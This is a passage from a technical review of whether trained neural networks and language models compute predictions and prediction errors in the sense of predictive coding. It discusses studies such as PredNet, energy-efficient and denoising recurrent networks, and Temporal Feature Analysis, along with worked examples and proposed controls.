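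Two later studies tested for signs of prediction in the recordings themselves. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a podcast, and found that a representation of the upcoming word predicted activity several hundred milliseconds before the word began. Charlotte Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and Jean-Rémi King (2023) used brain scans of 304 people listening to stories, and found that adding representations of upcoming words to that of the current word improved the match with brain activity, most strongly for words about eight positions ahead.

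Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth object that language models may match the brain simply because they learn features that are useful for many purposes. A brain that tracks grammar, topic and meaning would resemble such a model even if it never predicted a word. They found that a representation's ability to transfer to other language tasks explains its match with the brain at least as well as its ability to predict words does. Within a single model, the layers best at predicting the next word matched the brain less well than other layers did, which a shared goal of next-word prediction does not obviously explain.

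A defender can reply that the last layers have to turn the model's representation into a choice of word, which a brain need not do in the same way. Training these models to predict did produce their useful features, but the brain may have acquired its own differently.

The evidence from brain activity before a word begins has a separate problem, which is that the upcoming word is related to the words a person has just heard. After "salt and", for example, a representation of "pepper" can correlate with brain activity that is only a response to "salt". Inés Schönmann and colleagues tested this in 2025 by replacing the brain recordings with representations of the preceding words or with the sound of the speech. Neither makes predictions, yet both showed the pattern that earlier work had treated as a sign of prediction.

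Some of the high scores may also have simpler causes. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. When neighbouring moments of a recording are split between the training and test data, closeness in time predicts much of the activity, and a measure of this alone outperformed the language models. In one dataset, sentence length and word position accounted for the success of an untrained model.

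Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tracked the match with the brain as one family of language models trained. It rose early, along with the models' command of grammar, then levelled off while their other abilities kept improving. This fits Antonello and Huth's account, in which grammatical features matter more than prediction itself. But models eventually predict the next word better than people do, so even if the brain predicts words, the best predictor may not be the model that resembles it most. A fairer test would train networks of the same design on the same text, some to predict the next word and others on a different objective that produces equally useful features.

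## Do trained networks compute prediction errors?

To compute a prediction error in predictive coding's sense, a network has to subtract its own prediction from its input and use the difference in later processing. A network can predict accurately without doing this. In some studies, such as the experiments on V-JEPA, researchers calculate the errors themselves, which doesn't show that the network computes them. Researchers therefore look for signs of the subtraction in the network's activity, but each of the common signs has other possible causes.

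| Sign | What else could produce it | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read a prediction from the activity | The next input resembles the current one, or the activity keeps a trace of earlier inputs | Predicting from the inputs alone, and testing an untrained network |
| Expected inputs cause weaker responses | Adaptation to repeated inputs, or a smaller change in the stimulus | Showing the same input where it is expected and where it is not |
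| A decoder can read the error from the activity | The activity holds the input and the prediction, and the decoder subtracts them | Changing the prediction while keeping the input the same |
| Some units seem to hold predictions and others errors | The criteria for sorting units would find such groups in any network | Silencing each group |

Adaptation is the most familiar alternative explanation. Suppose a unit's response halves every time an input repeats. It responds to the sequence A, A, A, B with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, as an error unit might if the network had come to predict A. To separate the two explanations, researchers can train the network on the alternating sequence A, B, A, B. A second A in a row is then unexpected, so an error unit should respond strongly to it, while an adapting unit should respond weakly.

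Decoding a prediction error from a network is also limited evidence that the network computes it, because the decoder may do the subtraction itself. If one unit holds the input $x$ and another holds the prediction $p$, a linear decoder with weights of 1 and −1 gives exactly $x-p$, even though no unit in the network responds to the error.

### Networks trained to save energy

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, asked whether error computation would develop in a network that nobody had wired for it. They showed recurrent networks sequences of ten handwritten digits in counting order, with 0 following 9. Each of the 784 units received the brightness of one pixel, which the network could not turn down, and training changed only the connections between units. With $\mathbf{x}_t$ as the image at time $t$ and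 $\mathbf{h}_t$ as the units' outputs, the network and its loss were

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + W\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{a}_t), \qquad L = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t}\sum_i|a_{t,i}|$$

for $N$ units and $T$ time steps. The loss is the average size of the units' total input, which stands in for the energy that neurons spend on firing and on sending signals to each other.

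A unit can reach a total of zero only if the other units cancel its pixel. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.9, they have to send −0.9 before the image arrives. The trained networks learned to send an inhibitory image of the next digit, and this image became more precise as the sequence went on.

The loss almost guarantees this result. Minimising $|x+p|$ is the same as predicting the input with the sign reversed, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the loss doesn't require separate groups of units for predictions and errors, so any such division is a real finding.

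Units counted as prediction units if their total input stayed away from zero late in the sequence, even though training pushed it towards zero. They counted as error units if their average response changed when a digit appeared out of order. On average, each network had about 17 prediction units and 552 error units. The prediction units were mostly near the edges of the image, where pixels are nearly always black, which leaves the units available for other functions.

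The best evidence for the division comes from silencing the prediction units. The networks then stopped improving as the sequence went on, and their prediction stayed close to the median of all digit images. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The result held for small colour photographs, although those networks had only about two prediction units each.

It is less clear that saving energy was the cause. When Ali and colleagues penalised only the units' outputs, the networks used broad, imprecise inhibition instead of predicting each digit. Adding a penalty on the weights made these networks competitive in energy use, but they still relied on broad inhibition, so a network can save energy without making precise predictions.

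Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, applied the same kind of loss to a network that received patches of an image and signals about its own simulated eye movements. The network learned to inhibit the input it would receive after each movement. This prediction is harder because the network had to compute where in the image its next patch would come from, but the loss again rewards cancelling the input. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extended the approach to units that communicate in brief pulses, as most neurons do.

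Training can also produce weak responses to expected inputs without error units. Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, gave a five-layer network an image of a digit at the bottom and a label at the top. They trained each layer to have low activity when the two matched and high activity when they did not. After training, mismatches caused a wave of activity that began in the early layers, even though the label entered at the top. The order of this wave is interesting, but the stronger response to mismatches is a direct result of the training loss.

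### Networks trained to remove noise

Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, avoided this problem by using a loss with no term for energy or future inputs. They turned 700 compositions by Bach into sequences of chords, each a list of 12 numbers showing which notes of the scale are sounding. They added random noise to the numbers and trained recurrent networks to recover the current chord. They trained five networks for each combination of 14 noise levels (standard deviations from 0.001 to 2) and six network sizes (8 to 256 units), for a total of 420.

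Prediction can help with this task even though the network never has to output a prediction. Suppose a note is either on (1) or off (0), the network receives 0.8, and the preceding music suggests only a 10 per cent chance that the note is on. With noise of 0.1, the value 0.8 is overwhelming evidence that the note is on, and the context hardly matters. With noise of 0.4, the evidence favours "on" by only 6.5 to 1, so the probability that the note is on is 42 per cent with the context and 87 per cent without it. With noise of 2, the value is almost useless, but the earlier chords are just as noisy, so it is also hard to learn which chords usually follow which.

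After training, Gupta and Tabas froze the networks and fitted a linear readout that predicted the next chord from their activity. They tested the readout on 140 pieces not used in training and compared it with several benchmarks. One benchmark predicted the next chord from the current noisy chord. A more demanding one used the current chord without noise, which the networks never received. A 256-unit network trained to predict showed how well such a network could do.

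The table shows results for networks with 64 units. The middle column gives the chance of reading all 12 notes correctly without context, calculated with Gupta and Tabas's formula, which treats each note as independent and equally likely to be on or off.

| Noise | Chords readable without context | Prediction compared with the noise-free benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Nearly all | About equal |
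| 0.15 to 0.4 | 99% to 26% | Better |
| 0.6 | 7% | About equal |
| Above 0.6 | Under 7% | Worse |

The networks thus held extra information about the next chord only where context was both useful and learnable. This dependence on noise is good evidence that the task led them to keep predictive information. But the benchmark used only one chord, and an untrained recurrent network, which Gupta and Tabas did not test, also retains some information about earlier chords. The networks trained with little noise are a partial control, since they had the same design and showed no advantage, but their training may have led them to discard information about earlier chords.

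Gupta and Tabas then looked for errors. In one piece, the change in a network's state from one chord to the next had a correlation of 0.85 with the prediction error. Much of this came from the music, since a large change of chord tends to cause both a large change of state and a large error. They removed the linear effect of the chord change $c$ with a partial correlation. For error $e$ and state change $s$, it is

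$$r_{es\mid c} = \frac{r_{es}-r_{ec}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ec}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}$$

For example, if $r_{es}$ is 0.85 and the other two correlations are 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.21. In the 64-unit networks, the average partial correlation was highest, at 0.29, when the noise level was 0.4. Even then, the error accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance in the state change that remains after this correction.

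At moderate noise, a linear decoder could also read the error from the activity of the 64-unit networks, and did so better than a decoder that received the current and previous noisy chords. However, the activity has to hold an estimate of the current chord and may still hold part of the earlier prediction, so the decoder could be computing the error itself by subtracting one from the other.

Even a state change in proportion to the error does not require error units. A system that combines a prediction $p$ with an input $x$ can calculate its new estimate in two equivalent ways:

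$$p + K(x-p) = (1-K)\,p + Kx$$

where $K$ is the weight on the input. With $p=1$, $x=2$ and $K=0.5$, both give 1.5. The first way computes an error and the second takes a weighted average, but in both cases the estimate moves by half the error. Gupta and Tabas therefore provide evidence that denoising can lead a network to predict, but not that the network uses predictive coding to do it. To find out, they would have to change the prediction inside the network and watch the response to the next chord.

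### Is noise or energy the better explanation?

Gupta and Tabas dispute the energy explanation. They argue that a system has to transmit predictions to compute errors, and that this cancels much of the saving. Ali and colleagues' energy measure counts signals between units, so their networks saved energy overall. But the measure leaves out the energy used by long connections, which could matter in a brain that sends predictions from one area to another.

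Noise is a more plausible cause of prediction in artificial networks than a penalty on units' total input, because many networks train with some kind of noise, such as dropout, and few have such a penalty in their loss. The noise explanation can also be tested, since it implies that networks trained on nearly clean or extremely noisy inputs should gain little predictive information.

Predictions can help a network remove noise, but the network doesn't need to subtract them from its input, because a weighted average of the prediction and the input removes noise equally well. An energy penalty can favor subtraction, since cancelling an expected input reduces activity. Both explanations could therefore be right, with noise accounting for the prediction and energy for the subtraction. Training the same denoising networks with and without an energy penalty, and then changing their predictions,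 would show whether subtraction depends on the penalty.

### PredNet and its error units

Other researchers have built the subtraction into the network. The best-known example is PredNet, which *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018) compares with the visual system. In each layer, representation units predict the layer's next input, and error units subtract the prediction from the actual input. One set of error units carries positive differences and another carries negative ones. If the input is 5 and the prediction is 3, the first set has an activity of 2 and the second has an activity of 0. The errors go to the next layer up and back to the representation units, which also receive signals from the layer above.

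Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on videos from a camera on a car. Its units then reproduced many effects seen in the brain, including bursts of activity when an image appears or disappears, endstopping, and responses to illusory contours, edges that people see where none exist. When the researchers cut the feedback from the third of its four layers to the second, endstopping became weaker, as it does in monkeys when experimenters cool a higher visual area.

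PredNet is also useful for testing signs of error computation, because its designers know which units compute errors. Lotter and colleagues trained it on five pairs of images and then broke up the pairs. Unexpected images caused larger responses in the error units, but also in the representation units and the units that hold the layer's input. A stronger response to unexpected images therefore does not identify the error units, even in a network known to have them.

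Some of the brain-like effects also have other explanations. PredNet responded more strongly to caricatures of faces than to average faces, as neurons in monkeys do, but an untrained PredNet did too. Training on rotating faces strengthened the effect. An ordinary network trained to match pictures of the same face showed a weaker version of it.

Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, questioned whether PredNet follows predictive coding theory. They trained it on videos of people handling objects, which have more pauses and harder-to-predict movement than driving videos. The network often just copied the last frame, and when several movements were possible, it blurred the moving region. The average error also grew from lower to higher layers, whereas under the theory each level should explain part of the signal and leave less for the next.

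Rane and colleagues also found that PredNet predicted frames better when it was trained to reduce only the lowest layer's errors. They took this as further evidence against predictive coding, in which every level reduces its own errors. This is weak evidence because the lowest layer's errors are the frame prediction errors, so a network trained only on them has an obvious advantage. According to Gütlin and colleagues, training on the errors in all layers makes PredNet's features better for classification.

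Attempts to use PredNet as a model of human perception have had mixed results. An earlier study reported that it reproduces the "Rotating Snakes" illusion, in which a still image seems to move. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, re-examined the claim and found the effect inconsistent. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether PredNet and 15 other networks group parts of an image into wholes, as people do, and found that none did so in their early or middle layers. This counts against these networks as models of human vision, but it is not direct evidence about prediction errors.

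There is better evidence that built-in error correction can matter for perception. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) added predictive feedback to an image network, and the network's reconstructions then contained illusory contours. The effect depended on the error correction and on earlier training with natural images. The result doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop error correction through training.

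### Does subtraction make a network more like the brain?

Gütlin and colleagues compared the classical mechanism with alternatives in a family of models they call Predictive Brain Networks. They set six requirements for a predictive coding system. It must have a hierarchy of similar levels, a part that generates predictions, and separate groups of units for predictions and errors. It must also learn from the mismatch between prediction and input, use only nearby signals to learn, and make predictions that express uncertainty. A network can meet all six requirements without subtracting the prediction from the input.

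Each level of their networks has an encoder, which compresses the input from the level below, and a decoder, which predicts the next input. They built six variants:

| Variant | Main training loss | Reach of error signals in training | Subtracts the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None | No |
| Backprop | Contrastive, at the top level | Whole network | No |
| Backprop + local loss | Contrastive, at each level | Whole network | No |
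| Local gradients (main variant) | Contrastive, at each level | One level | No |
| Local gradients + subtract | Contrastive, at each level | One level | Yes |
| Classic | Squared error, at each level | One level | Yes |

They trained the networks on short videos and used representational similarity analysis to compare them with scans of seven visual regions in people looking at 515 photographs. They also compared the scans with two standard networks trained to label photographs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. The main variant matched the scans significantly better than the standard networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The two variants that subtract the prediction were significantly worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons and better in 2. These two variants matched the early visual cortex well, but not the higher areas.

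All five trained variants resembled the brain more closely in every region than a PredNet of similar size trained on the same videos. The untrained variant did not differ significantly from PredNet. So the architecture alone does not explain the main variant's success, and PredNet's error units did not make it significantly closer to the brain than an untrained network of a different design.

Gütlin and colleagues suggest that subtracting the prediction from the input removes information that higher levels need. If the input is 10 and the prediction is 9, the next level receives 1. It also receives 1 if the input is 4 and the prediction is 3, so it cannot distinguish the two cases from this signal alone. Yet the brain's higher visual areas respond robustly to familiar, predictable objects.

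Defenders of the classical theory can reply that in Rao and Ballard's model, the predictable content remains in the units that hold the estimate. The failure may therefore result from this way of building subtraction into a deep network. The test may also have put subtraction at a disadvantage, because it presented each photograph three times in a row. A repeated still image is easy to predict, so subtraction leaves little of it. However, the comparison with the brain could also use activity from the first presentation.

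The figure of 21 out of 28 combines two variants, and only one of them isolates the effect of subtraction. The classic variant also uses a different loss, is given no altered versions of the videos and lacks a memory component that the other networks have. The results count against classical subtraction as a way to build brain-like networks, but they don't rule out that the brain uses it.

They also do not show that the main variant succeeds because it computes errors. It is trained with a contrastive loss that rewards distinguishing the true future from false ones, as in contrastive predictive coding (2018), and on images that are randomly cropped, blurred and changed in hue. Other methods without error units also use such losses and image changes. The two backprop variants, which meet fewer of the requirements, also did well, with 16 significant wins and 2 losses in 28 comparisons.

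Gütlin and colleagues also reproduced an experiment in which monkeys learned that one face follows another. In the main variant, errors caused by an unexpected viewing angle faded faster than errors caused by an unexpected person, as they had in the monkeys. But the researchers calculated these errors by subtracting the decoder's prediction from the encoder's activity. The match supports the claim that the network's predictions change over time as the brain's do, but it doesn't show whether any of the network's units represent this difference.

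### Predictive coding as a way to learn

Some researchers use predictive coding to train networks, which is separate from what the trained networks compute. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022) review the method's close relationship to backpropagation in *Predictive Coding*. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that the two methods can produce nearly the same weight changes, although predictive coding uses only local errors.

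A network with one unit per layer shows why. The input is $x=1$, the hidden unit's activity is $h$, the two weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.5$, and the target output is $y=1$. An ordinary forward pass gives $h=1$ and an output of 0.5, so the output error is 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies this by $w_2$ to get a hidden error signal of 0.25. Predictive coding holds the output at the target and lets $h$ settle where it minimises

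$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-w_1x)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(y-w_2h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h=1.2$, with errors of 0.2 in the hidden unit and 0.4 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error times the activity that feeds into it:

| Method | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Predictive coding | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Both methods change the weights in the same direction by similar amounts, so they don't necessarily produce different representations. Without a target, $h$ settles at $w_1x$ and both errors are zero. So this network computes errors while it learns, but after training it responds to an input exactly as an ordinary network with the same weights would.

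The learning method can still make a difference when it restricts the error signals more severely. In the retina model described earlier, limiting these signals was enough to change the filters from oriented to centre-surround. Gütlin and colleagues measured how much brain activity each network's decoder explained beyond what its encoder explained. In three of the seven regions, this amount was larger for the main variant than for the backprop variant. But the backprop variant also had a contrastive loss only at the top level, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of how far the error signals could travel.

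### Predictable and novel activity in language models

A standard transformer can do little predictive coding of the kind Rao and Ballard described, because its layers only pass signals forward while it processes a word, and attention gives each layer information about earlier words only from the layers below it. A prediction formed in a late layer therefore cannot reach the early layers when the next word arrives, unless the model writes the predicted word and reads it back. Later layers could still subtract the prediction from their own activity.

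Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, divided the activity of language models in a way that resembles predictive coding. They started from a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which treat each token's activity as independent of the activity for earlier tokens. In the models they studied, a combination of the patterns for the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current pattern. By comparison, 500 random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions would account for only about 22 per cent of a random pattern's variance.

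Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes the activity at each token as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{p,t} + \mathbf{x}_{n,t}$$

The predictable part $\mathbf{x}_{p,t}$ is a combination of features from earlier tokens, which a small attention layer selects. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, the novel part $\mathbf{x}_{n,t}$. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders did.

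The predictable part changed slowly and stayed similar within one event of a story, while the novel part varied with individual words. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part grouped the words by the correct reading, while ordinary sparse autoencoders grouped them by the misleading one. Separating the two parts is therefore useful for studying how a model represents context.

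The analysis does the subtraction, so it does not show that the model itself subtracts anything. The same method could divide any sequence with some regularity, such as daily temperatures, into a predictable part and a remainder. A real prediction would also have to be ready before the word arrived, but the attention layer uses the current activity to select which earlier features to combine, so the predictable part is not a forecast.

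The results also fit poorly with the idea that the layer passes on only errors. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's size, although the novel part explained more of the variance. If the model had removed what the context predicts, the predictable part should have been much smaller. But the layer could still contain error signals alongside the predictable part, since predictive coding needs some units to hold the estimate.

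A direct test would change the model's prediction without changing the text. After "salt and", an experimenter could replace the activity that encodes the prediction "pepper" with that for "vinegar", then give the model the word "pepper". If later layers subtract the prediction, this edit should restore the part of their activity at "pepper" that the original prediction would have cancelled, and remove whatever the "vinegar" prediction cancels. Stronger predictions should cause larger shifts. Because editing earlier activity can also disturb later words through attention, the experimenter would need to compare the result with edits of equal size that leave the prediction unchanged.
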